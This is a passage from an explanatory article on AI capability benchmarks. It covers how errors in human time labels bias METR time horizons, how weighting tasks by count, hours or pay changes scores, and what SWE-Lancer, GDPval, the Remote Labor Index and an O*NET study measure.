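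But Epoch's scores suggest that the change may have been more gradual. The best non-reasoning systems gained about 4 points in the 15 months to June 2024 and nearly 8 in the following eight months, though the intervals on the early scores are several points wide. Lewis also doubts that the ECI and METR's horizons confirm each other. Test makers design benchmarks with current systems in mind, which could distort both measures in the same way. A program can also score many of the tasks behind both measures, and developers can train their systems on tasks like these.

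The choice of units doesn't affect which system is ahead or the predicted success rates on particular tasks. An evaluator can therefore avoid the problem by reporting a difference in ability as a difference in success rates. The one-unit gap between D and E, for example, is the difference between solving Task 3 in 27% of runs and in 50%.

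## Allowing for errors in the human times

METR's standard method treats each task's human time as exact, and Nguyen and Fithian's models do the same. Nguyen and Fithian list accurate human times among the conditions for a meaningful horizon, but they assume that METR's are accurate enough. Many of METR's times come from a few timed attempts or an expert's guess, so some must be wrong. Running more tasks doesn't remove the resulting bias, but an evaluator can estimate its size.

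### Why the errors do not average out

When a system attempts many tasks, its lucky successes and unlucky failures tend to cancel out. Errors in the human times don't cancel out in the same way, because they put tasks in the wrong place on the difficulty scale.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example labels one in five of the 2-hour tasks as 16-hour tasks, and one in five of the 16-hour tasks as 2-hour tasks. The test has 25 2-hour tasks and only five 16-hour tasks, so nine tasks end up with a 16-hour label, and five of those really take 2 hours. System A solves half of the 2-hour tasks and a tenth of the 16-hour tasks, so its success rate on the nine tasks labeled as 16-hour tasks is 32% instead of 10%. A test with ten times as many tasks of each length would also give 32%.

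The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, with a slope of 0.82 instead of 1.06, because tasks with the same label now differ in true length, which makes success rates at different labels more alike. Its 50% horizon rises from 2 hours to 3 because very long labels are more often too long than too short. Most of the longest tasks in METR's suite probably also have labels that are too long, according to Alexander Barry's analysis for METR. The strongest systems' 50% horizons depend most on these tasks, so those horizons are likely too long.

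The 80% horizon tends to be too short because, as Barry points out, it is more sensitive to long tasks labelled as too short than to short tasks labelled as too long. When a system fails a 2-hour task labelled as 5 minutes, it appears to have failed an easy task. Such labels may explain some of the odd failures that flatten METR's curves.

### How large the errors are

Barry measured the errors in two ways. For timed attempts, he assumed that each successful person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and he estimated the size of that factor from tasks that several people had completed. For estimates, he compared METR's figures with the actual completion times on tasks that METR had estimated before anyone completed them.

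He found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of about 4. So a task estimated at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 30.

On the natural logarithmic scale, these errors have a standard deviation of 0.78 (variance 0.61) for a single attempt and 1.05 (variance 1.1) for an estimate. Taking the geometric mean of several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts, so three successful attempts have an error variance of 0.2. METR (2026) relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks, so its human times are least reliable for the tasks that determine the leading systems' horizons.

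Extreme errors may also be more common than Barry's method allows for. Korenblit, a data science student, reanalysed METR's individual timings and found more very large errors than would be expected under the log-normal distribution that Barry assumed. Korenblit also used Barry's figure that about 60% of estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the measured time, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.25 for estimates. Replacing a much smaller value with this one changed Korenblit's results little.

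All these measurements predate METR's November 2026 update, which includes much longer tasks. Time estimates for those tasks could be further off than estimates for tasks that take a day.

### How far the curve flattens

Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. For a straight line, they calculate it from the variance of the true values and the variance of the errors:

attenuation ratio = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

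The fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by this ratio. Suppose system A takes a larger test in which the true human times centre on 2 hours and their natural logarithms have a variance of 4, so about two thirds of the tasks take between 16 minutes and 15 hours. If every label is an expert's estimate, with an error variance of 1.1, the ratio is 4 / 5.1, or 0.78. A's fitted slope is then about 0.83 instead of 1.06, and its estimated 80% horizon is about 23 minutes instead of 32. With three successful timings per task, the ratio would be 0.95 and the estimated 80% horizon about 30 minutes.

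A's 50% horizon stays at 2 hours because it is in the middle of the range, where labels are as likely to be too long as too short. Other systems' estimated horizons move away from the middle. A true horizon of 12 hours, six times the middle value, would appear to be nearly 20 hours (2 × 6^(1/0.78)), and a true horizon of 20 minutes would appear to be about 12 minutes.

The ratio is only an approximation for the slope of a logistic curve. Tasks with the same label still differ in true length, and so in how often A solves them, and averaging over those differences flattens the curve further. If both the logarithms of the true times and the errors follow a normal distribution, A's 80% horizon in this example would be about 17 minutes, not 23. The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true lengths. If experts guessed close to a typical length to be safe, the curve would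 flatten less.

Errors in the human times distort the slope less when task lengths vary widely, because the true variance is then large compared with the error variance. Task lengths in the original study spanned roughly a factor of 10,000, and METR reports that adding random errors to the human times had minimal impact on the results. Systems at the time were also further from the top of the range.

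### Capping the labels and adding noise

Barry tried two ways of estimating how much the errors matter for recent systems. The simpler one was to count every task labelled above 8 hours as an 8-hour task. He thought several tasks really do take at least 8 hours, which makes this a cautious limit.

Capping reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by 10–15% and had less effect on older systems and on 80% horizons. A cut of that size would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 10 and 11. Barry expected shorter labels to shorten the horizons in any case, but some systems' 50% horizons stayed above 8 hours. He took this as a sign that the long horizons were not caused by gross overestimates of long tasks. This is weak evidence, because no label in the capped data exceeds 8 hours, so any horizon above that depends entirely on the equation. Capping also shortens correct labels and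 does not correct a 2-hour task labelled as 6 hours.

The other method, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds errors to the data to estimate what the results would be without any, because an evaluator can't remove the existing ones. Barry added random errors of several sizes to the human times, made 200 altered datasets for each size, and refitted the curve to every one. He then fitted a trend to the resulting horizons and extended it backwards to where the human times would have no errors. For example, if doubling the error variance raised a horizon by 50% on average, his trend would imply that removing the existing errors would divide the horizon by 1.5.

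For Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The next table gives the corrected horizons under four of the curves Barry tried.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 7.6 hours | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 1 hour 25 minutes |
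| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| Common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The longest of the four 50% horizons was 43% longer than the shortest before the correction and only 15% longer after it. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from differences in how errors in the labels affect them. Their agreement after the correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four corrections use the same assumed error sizes and the same kind of extrapolation.

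The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added as much noise as he thought the data already contained, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. Reversing that effect would put the corrected horizon between about 5 and 12 hours. For systems before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction barely changed the 50% horizon but consistently raised the 80% horizon, as expected from the attenuation ratio for systems nearer the middle of the range.

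Errors in the human times of a few tasks can also matter more than the average error. Without the public tasks in METR's suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry traced this mainly to the RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its runs on each of four of these problems, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in no more than 50% on any of the four. METR chose the eight-hour length of these problems instead of measuring it, so if they take people less time, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is too long.

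### Errors in one direction

If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, because the fitted curve depends only on the ratio between the horizon and the human time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, considered an error as large as the typical spread between people who do the same task. Such an error moved horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. System A's 50% horizon would then be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours instead of 2 hours.

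An error of this size is quite possible. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap between outside contractors and the programmers who maintained the code, so a reader who has the wrong group in mind could misjudge a horizon by more than a factor of 2.3. But an error that affects all tasks equally leaves the ranking of systems unchanged, and the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

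By comparison, allowing for random errors in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. The intervals were already wide because the suite has so few tasks. This small figure is compatible with Barry's much larger adjustment for Opus 4.6, because widening an interval does not correct a bias.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, because METR has not published the necessary data, which ErnestScribbler has requested. If METR did assign tasks this way, the human times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the size of the error would vary with task difficulty.

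### Counting failed attempts

METR leaves out failed human attempts, which also biases its estimates of how long tasks take humans. Survival analysis can include these attempts as censored times, which are known only to exceed some value.

Successful and failed attempts enter the likelihood differently. A success after 2 hours contributes the probability density at 2 hours, which is how likely a person is to finish at about that time. A failure after 6 hours contributes the probability that a person needs more than 6 hours. The evaluator then finds the typical time that makes the whole record most probable.

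In the invented task, three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up after 6. The three successes alone give a typical time of 2 hours. If people's times vary as much as Barry found, only 8% of people would need more than 6 hours, so the failure would be surprising. A longer typical time makes the failure less surprising but fits the three successes less well. The best compromise is about 2 hours 55 minutes, at which 18% of people would need more than 6 hours. If the fourth person had given up after half an hour, the typical time would have risen from 2 hours by only about 3 minutes, because almost everyone needs more than half an hour.

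In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raised METR's time horizons by 28–47%. This supports the argument in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* that the published figures are too low.

The reasons people failed determine how much of the increase to accept. The usual censored calculation assumes that people who stop at a given moment would have needed about as much more time as those who carry on. If people stop because the work is going badly, even this calculation gives times that are too short. If they stop because they lack a skill that any qualified person would have, their failures are weak evidence about the task, and the calculation gives times that are too long. METR has played down its data on how often people succeed, partly because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Interviews with people who gave up could help distinguish these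 cases.

For the strongest systems, correcting for random errors lowers the estimated horizon, while correcting for failed attempts raises it. If the 28–47% increase for failed attempts applied to Opus 4.6 after Barry's SIMEX correction for random errors, its 50% horizon would be about 10 to 11 hours, close to the published 12. This calculation is rough, since the two analyses were separate and a joint one could give a different answer.

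Better timings would reduce the need for such corrections. Timing two successful attempts instead of using an expert's estimate would cut the error variance from 1.1 to about 0.3. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

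## Weighting tasks by frequency, hours and money

Accurate human times improve a time horizon estimate, but a company needs a weighted success rate to estimate how much of its workload a system would complete, and that rate depends on the weights. In the worked example, system A scores 76% and system B 63% when every task counts once. With the same task results, B scores higher than A when tasks are weighted by hours or money.

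Suppose people earn $40 an hour for the 15-minute tasks, $60 an hour for the 2-hour tasks and $100 an hour for the 16-hour tasks.

| Human time | Tasks | Total hours | Total pay | A: success | B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 70 | 17.5 | $700 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 25 | 50 | $3,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 5 | 80 | $8,000 | 10% | 30% |
| All | 100 | 147.5 | $11,700 | | |

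Weighted by hours, A completes 33% of the work (0.9 × 17.5 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 48.75 of 147.5 hours) and B completes 42% (61.25 hours). Weighted by pay, A completes 25% ($2,930 of $11,700) and B completes 38% ($4,390).

A is 20 points ahead on the short tasks and 20 points behind on the long ones, so it wins overall whenever the short tasks have more total weight. The test has 14 short tasks for every long one, so A falls behind once each long task counts as much as more than 14 short ones. A long task counts as much as 64 short ones when tasks are weighted by hours and 160 when they are weighted by pay, so A loses under both. If tasks were weighted by the square root of hours, a long task would count as much as 8 short ones, and A would stay ahead.

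### Choosing a weight

A help desk that wants to know how many of its requests a system can close should count requests. Its own logs show how frequent each kind is, but they cover only the work people already think to send it. A manager planning staff numbers needs the share of labour hours, and a finance department needs the share of the wage bill. These two shares differ here because better-paid people do the long tasks.

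Someone assessing danger would weight each task by the harm it would do if the system completed it. If the five long tasks were breaking into company networks and the rest were harmless, A would score 10% and B 30%. These averages could understate the danger, since an attacker may need only one success. If the results were independent, A would complete at least one of the five break-ins 41% of the time, and B 83% of the time.

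People who want to weight tasks by value usually use price instead, but a task can be worth far more than its price. A client who pays $200 for a logo expects it to be worth at least $200, but it might bring in $250 or $20,000. Prices also depend on how many people can do the work. If twice as many people learned to design logos, the price would fall, even though each logo would be as useful as before. A money-weighted average also leaves out unpaid work, because it has no price.

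Prices also go out of date, so a score weighted by last year's prices reflects last year's market. AI may make prices go out of date faster. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026 with data from the freelance site Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

### How weights move the average

For any two quantities, the average of their product equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. Applying this to weight and success, and dividing by the average weight, gives:

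weighted average = plain average + (covariance of weight and success) / (average weight)

The covariance is the average, over all the tasks, of the product of two differences: the task's weight minus the average weight, and its success rate minus the average success rate. It is negative if the system does worse on the tasks that count for more.

With hours as the weight, the average weight in the example is 1.475 hours. Dividing A's covariance of −0.634 by 1.475 gives −0.43, so A's score falls by 43 points, from 76% to 33%. B's success depends less on task length, so its covariance is only −0.317 and its score falls by 21 points, from 63% to 42%, which puts it above A.

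If weight and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the weights leave the average where it was, however unequal they are. (They still make the estimate less precise.) The size of the change also has a limit, because the last term of the formula equals:

correlation × (standard deviation of weights / average weight) × standard deviation of success

For A, this is −0.81 × 2.32 × 0.229 = −0.43, as before. An evaluator who has only a published average can use this version to judge how much other weights might change that average.

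### SWE-Lancer

Some tests use tasks from paid work but count every task equally, while others, such as SWE-Lancer, also calculate a score weighted by money. SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, with payouts totaling $1 million. In some jobs the system writes code, which has to pass automated tests. In others it acts as a manager choosing between proposals, and it succeeds if it picks the same one as the real manager.

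The main score is the share of the total available money that a system earns, so a $1,000 job counts as much as ten $100 jobs. The best system at the test's release, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned just over 40% of the total, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) reports that the model scored 81.4% on the programming jobs in the public part of SWE-Lancer, compared with 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The announcement doesn't specify whether this is a share of the jobs or of the dollars. The score also covers a different set of jobs from the original 40%, so the rise from 40% to 81% overstates or understates progress by an unknown amount. OpenAI has since moved on to other tests, and the results tables in its *GPT-6 Astra* include neither SWE-Lancer nor GDPval, OpenAI's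 broader test of professional work.

The ambiguity between jobs and dollars may matter less than it seems. If price and success are uncorrelated, as OpenAI found, a system earns the same share of the dollars as the share of jobs it completes. But that finding came from earlier systems and may not hold for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of work. OpenAI's researchers picked nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all, from lawyers to customer service representatives. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. The published scores use a public subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

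Other professionals from the same occupation compare the system's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the system wins or ties.

Money therefore determines which occupations are in the test, but not how much each task counts. The researchers value each task at its estimated hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. In the full set, these values run from $8.53 to $32,028.70, and the tasks at both extremes have the same weight. The researchers say median wages probably understate the cost of such experienced people.

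Weighting by dollars would probably lower the scores, because longer tasks tend to have higher dollar values and systems did worse on them. Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The 220 public tasks have an average value of $398, with a standard deviation of $599. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. By the formula above, even a weak correlation of −0.1 between dollar value and success could lower that figure by as much as 7 percentage points.

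The definition of success matters even more. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, about 48% acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and about 23% better than the human's work. If the sample was typical, about 82% of all of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, more than twice its win rate.

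Scores have risen quickly. The best system in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The gap between systems can depend on how ties are counted. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro beat the standard GPT-5.2 by 74% to 71% on wins and ties together, but by 60% to 50% on wins alone.

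The testing company Artificial Analysis rates newer systems on the same tasks. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856 and, in sixth place, Claude Fable 5.2 at 1830. These are Elo ratings, which come from comparing systems with each other. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, Opus 5.5 would beat Fable 5.2 about 55% of the time. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the top three are effectively tied.

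Elo ratings can't be averaged into a share of work completed. The ratings don't use the human experts' work, as Brand and Burnham point out about an earlier version, so they don't give an absolute success rate. The systems could get the same ratings whether all of them produce usable work or none do.

GDPval's tasks are also better specified than most office work, since the instructions contain everything the system needs to know. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a system that can look up what happened.

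### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 whole projects that professionals had already completed, most of them freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and game development. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, but a few large ones raise both figures. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

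Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every deliverable fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time.

The headline figure, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass, so a $10,000 project counts as much as a $50 one. Mazeika and colleagues also report the dollars earned, which weights each project by its price. The first results were:

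| System | Projects completed | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Grok 4 ranks above GPT-5 by number of projects but below it by dollars, the same kind of reversal as between A and B. This reversal means little, because one more project of average price would have put Grok 4 ahead by dollars too. The low shares of dollars also don't prove that the systems could do only cheap work. Most projects cost much less than the average, so a handful picked at random would usually be cheap too.

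A third measure, autoflation, is the percentage by which AI reduces the total cost of all the projects when each is done by the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when humans do them, and AI completes the first for $5 and the second for $20. The total falls from $1,000 to $725, so autoflation is 27.5%, even though AI completes two thirds of the projects.

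Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which attempts failed. These costs can be large. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the top score in July as 16.1%.) Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If every attempt had used all of it, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average price of a project. Most attempts probably cost less, because the testers set the limit so that few projects would reach it.

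The systems also got more time and better software. In the first tests, according to Brand and Burnham, they had one hour per project and little of the relevant software came preinstalled. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. These changes can't explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of such improvements.

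The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four older systems matched the human one, about 3%. But the judge passed far too many projects from newer systems, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's (humans passed 6.3%) and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's (humans passed 8.3%). It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so a judge like this could help someone choose between two systems, but its pass rates would badly mislead someone estimating how much work either could do.

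The index leaves out work that involves a team or talking to the client. It also favours work that evaluators can look at or listen to in a web browser, so it contains a lot of multimedia work. Brand and Burnham conclude that near-perfect scores on the index or on GDPval would not mean that AI had automated whole professions, because both tests use well-defined, self-contained tasks. They expect people to spend more of their time delegating work and checking the results.

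### Why expensive jobs need not be harder

METR could not explain why success on SWE-Lancer didn't fall as prices rose. One possibility is that prices predict hours poorly, for instance because clients set them before anyone knows how long the job will take, or pay extra for urgent work. But such noise more often weakens a correlation than removes it. If half of the variation in prices were noise, the correlation between price and success would shrink by only about 30%.

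Another possibility is that the extra hours go into work that is easy for AI. In METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, the contractors needed much more time because they didn't know the code. A system that reads code quickly might lose much less time to this, so a job that takes a freelancer a long time and costs the client a lot could still not be especially hard for the system.

The Remote Labor Index suggests a third explanation, which is that the tasks mix different kinds of work. The systems it tested did no worse on tasks that took people longer, and if anything did slightly better, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons from it. The systems cannot do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game. They can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

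A system's success rate can fall with task length within every kind of work yet stay flat overall, if the mix of work changes with length. Suppose a system completes 60% of 4-hour programming jobs and 40% of 40-hour ones, but only 20% of 4-hour music jobs and none of the 40-hour ones. If programming makes up a quarter of the 4-hour jobs and three quarters of the 40-hour jobs, the system completes 30% of the jobs at both lengths. Plotting success separately for each kind of work would show the decline.

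This explanation fits the Remote Labor Index better than SWE-Lancer, where all the jobs involve software. But GDPval also mixes many occupations, as the Remote Labor Index does, and success on it did fall with task length. So an evaluator has to measure how success relates to price or length on each test rather than assume a relationship. If there is none, the evaluator needs the real prices and results to compute a money-weighted score, because a curve can't estimate missing ones.

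### When an attempt is worth making

Weights measure how much a task matters, but a chance of success at the task may still be worth nothing to the user. Whether that chance has value depends on the value of a correct result (V), the cost of acting on a wrong one (L), and the cost of checking (c). For simplicity, assume that a result is either right or wrong, that running the system is free, and that a failure caught in time costs only the check.

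If the user accepts every result unchecked, the expected gain with a success probability of p is pV − (1 − p)L. This is positive when:

p > L / (V + L)

If the user checks every result and the check never makes a mistake, the expected gain is pV − c, which is positive when:

p > c / V

The user can choose whether to check results, so the break-even probability is the smaller of the probabilities with and without checks. Suppose that a correct result is worth $100, a wrong one costs $1,900 and a check costs $20. The system then breaks even at a 95% success rate without checks and 20% with them. At a 90% success rate, the user would lose $100 per task without checks and gain $70 with them. Above 98.9%, the expected loss from mistakes is less than the $20 check, so the user would do better not to check.

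Real checks miss things. If a check catches only a share d of the failures, the break-even probability with checks becomes:

p > (c + (1 − d)L) / (V + (1 − d)L)

A check that misses one failure in ten would raise the break-even probability in the example from 20% to 72%, so the quality of the check can matter more than its price. METR observes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or above, which makes sense for work that is hard to check. Without checks, a 98% threshold means that a mistake costs 49 times as much as a correct result is worth.

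GDPval provides real figures for such a calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks an AI system to do a task, reviews the result and redoes the work from scratch if it isn't good enough. Doing a task unaided cost $361 on average, a review cost $86, and running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. Using the system this way therefore saves money if its win rate is above about 87/361, or 24%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have raised costs by 11%. GPT-5 won 39% and would have cut them by 15%, to $307.

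Later systems should save more. At GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, the average cost would be about $140, most of it for reviews, if a review still cost $86 and the system cost almost nothing to run. This calculation may overstate the cost, because it assumes the professional redoes every deliverable that lost its comparison, including the many that were acceptable.

On the other hand, it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or nearly 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. If the reviews caught none of these, GPT-5's saving of $54 per task would disappear once a catastrophe cost about $3,000 on average. If they caught nine in ten, the saving would disappear at about $30,000.

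Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the cost of retrying after a failure. Their formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, so a second try would lower GPT-5's average cost from $307 to $274. But if GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and always failed on the rest, a second try would only add reviews, and the average cost would rise to $360, almost what the work costs without AI. The actual cost is probably between these two figures, partly because a professional who has seen one failure can give better instructions.

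### Success that nobody can use

An average includes every success, even when finding it takes more time than it saves. In the worked example, B completes 30% of the 16-hour tasks, and these successes account for 24 of the 61 hours of work it completes. If checking B's result on one of these tasks takes 6 hours, the team would spend 30 hours checking all five and find an average of 1.5 correct results, which would save 24 hours. The team would do better not to use B for the 16-hour tasks.

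The next table assumes that checks catch every failure, a person redoes each failed task from scratch, and the team uses a system only where it saves time. The break-even rate is the checking time divided by the human time.

| Human time | Time to check | Break-even | A: hours saved | B: hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 20% | 12.25 | 8.75 |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 25% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
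| 16 hours | 6 hours | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | 24.75 | 21.25 |

B completes more of the work by hours than A (42% against 33%), but A saves the team more of its time (17% against 14%), so the ranking reverses again. If a long task took 2 hours to check instead of 6, its break-even success rate would fall to 12.5%. B would then save another 14 hours, for a total of about 35, but A's 10% success rate on long tasks would still be too low for the team to use it on them.

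The saving also depends on how well the team can predict which tasks A will solve. Suppose A always solves half of the 2-hour tasks and always fails the other half. A team that could tell them apart in advance would give A only the tasks it solves and skip the checks, which would save 25 hours on the 2-hour tasks instead of 12.5.

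## Applying an estimate to a different mix of tasks

A company that wants to use a published test result rarely has the same tasks as the test. It can still use the success curve. For each length of task in its own workload, it reads the success rate off the curve, multiplies it by that length's share of the work, and adds up the results:

expected success = sum of (share of tasks at each human time × success rate at that human time)

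Demographers compare death rates in much the same way, by applying each country's rate for every age group to one standard population.

Suppose a team is choosing between systems A and B. Half of its tasks take a person 1 hour, 30% take 4 hours and 20% take 8 hours.

| Human time | Share of tasks | A: success | B: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 68% | 57% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 32% | 43% |
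| 8 hours | 20% | 19% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 47% | 49% |

On the original test A scored 76% and B 63%, but on this team's work they would score nearly the same. The test contained no tasks of these three lengths, so the success rates for them come from the fitted curves. A team that cares about hours or money would weight each length by its share of hours or money instead of its share of tasks.

Looking up the team's average task length on the curve gives the wrong answer. The average is 3.3 hours, and A's success rate at that length is 37%, ten percentage points below the correct figure.

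### When equal human times mean unequal difficulty

The calculation assumes that tasks that take a person the same time are, on average, equally hard for the system in both places. This can easily be false, for example if the team's instructions leave out things everyone in the office knows, or if the work needs a program the system handles badly.

Suppose the team's tasks are harder than the test's, and this lowers the log-odds of success by 1 at every task length. A's expected success falls from 47% to 28% and B's from 49% to 26%, which are similar drops. But A's 50% horizon falls from 2 hours to 47 minutes, while B's falls from 2 hours to 10 minutes. B's curve is flatter, so the same shift in log-odds moves the point where it crosses 50% further. When a system's horizon is much shorter on one set of tasks than on another, its success rates may differ much less.

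The slope can also differ between the test and the workplace, in which case no single shift will correct the curve.

### Text tasks from across the economy

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how the curve changes outside software. The study, from MIT FutureTech, has results for 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-5 wrote six concrete examples of each task, and the study used one or two of them. Five systems from a pool of 41 answered each example. The systems date from June 2023 to August 2025, so the newest are now more than a year old.

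People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. In more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of the answers were usable without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better.

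Longer tasks were only slightly harder in Mertens and colleagues' study. The log-odds of a usable answer fell by 0.27 for every tenfold increase in human time, and their curve gives success rates of 67% on 15-minute tasks, 61% on 2-hour tasks and 55% on 16-hour tasks. For the same tenfold increase, the log-odds fall by 1.4 for the system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 from the section on fitting, and they fell by about 2 for most systems in METR's original study.

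On such a flat curve, horizons make little sense. Solving the equation gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.5 seconds. Small improvements in success rate also produce large changes in the horizon. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best systems' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to a little over 70%, while the length of task they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. They project that the best systems would succeed on 88–97% of the tasks by 2030 if the trend continued, and they regard this as an upper bound.

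The kind of work made more difference than its length. The next table covers 13 of the 22 job families, and the other nine had success rates between 55% and 68%.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average human time | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | no clear change |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours | no clear change |
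| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | no clear change |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours | −0.18 |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 |
| Arts, design, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours | −0.18 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
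| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | no clear change |

The legal tasks were about twice as long as the repair tasks, but going by the overall slope for task length, that difference explains only about 2 of the 19 points between them. Repair work ranks first because the study left out physical tasks, so systems got credit for the written part of a mechanic's job without having to fix the machine.

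### Why the curve is so flat

A flat curve could reflect office work itself or the way the study measured it. Pooling could be one cause, since a single curve for 41 systems can be flatter than each system's own. But when Mertens and colleagues fitted the systems separately, few of the curves were steeper than the pooled one. Allowing for differences in the systems' overall ability changed the slope only from 0.27 to 0.25.

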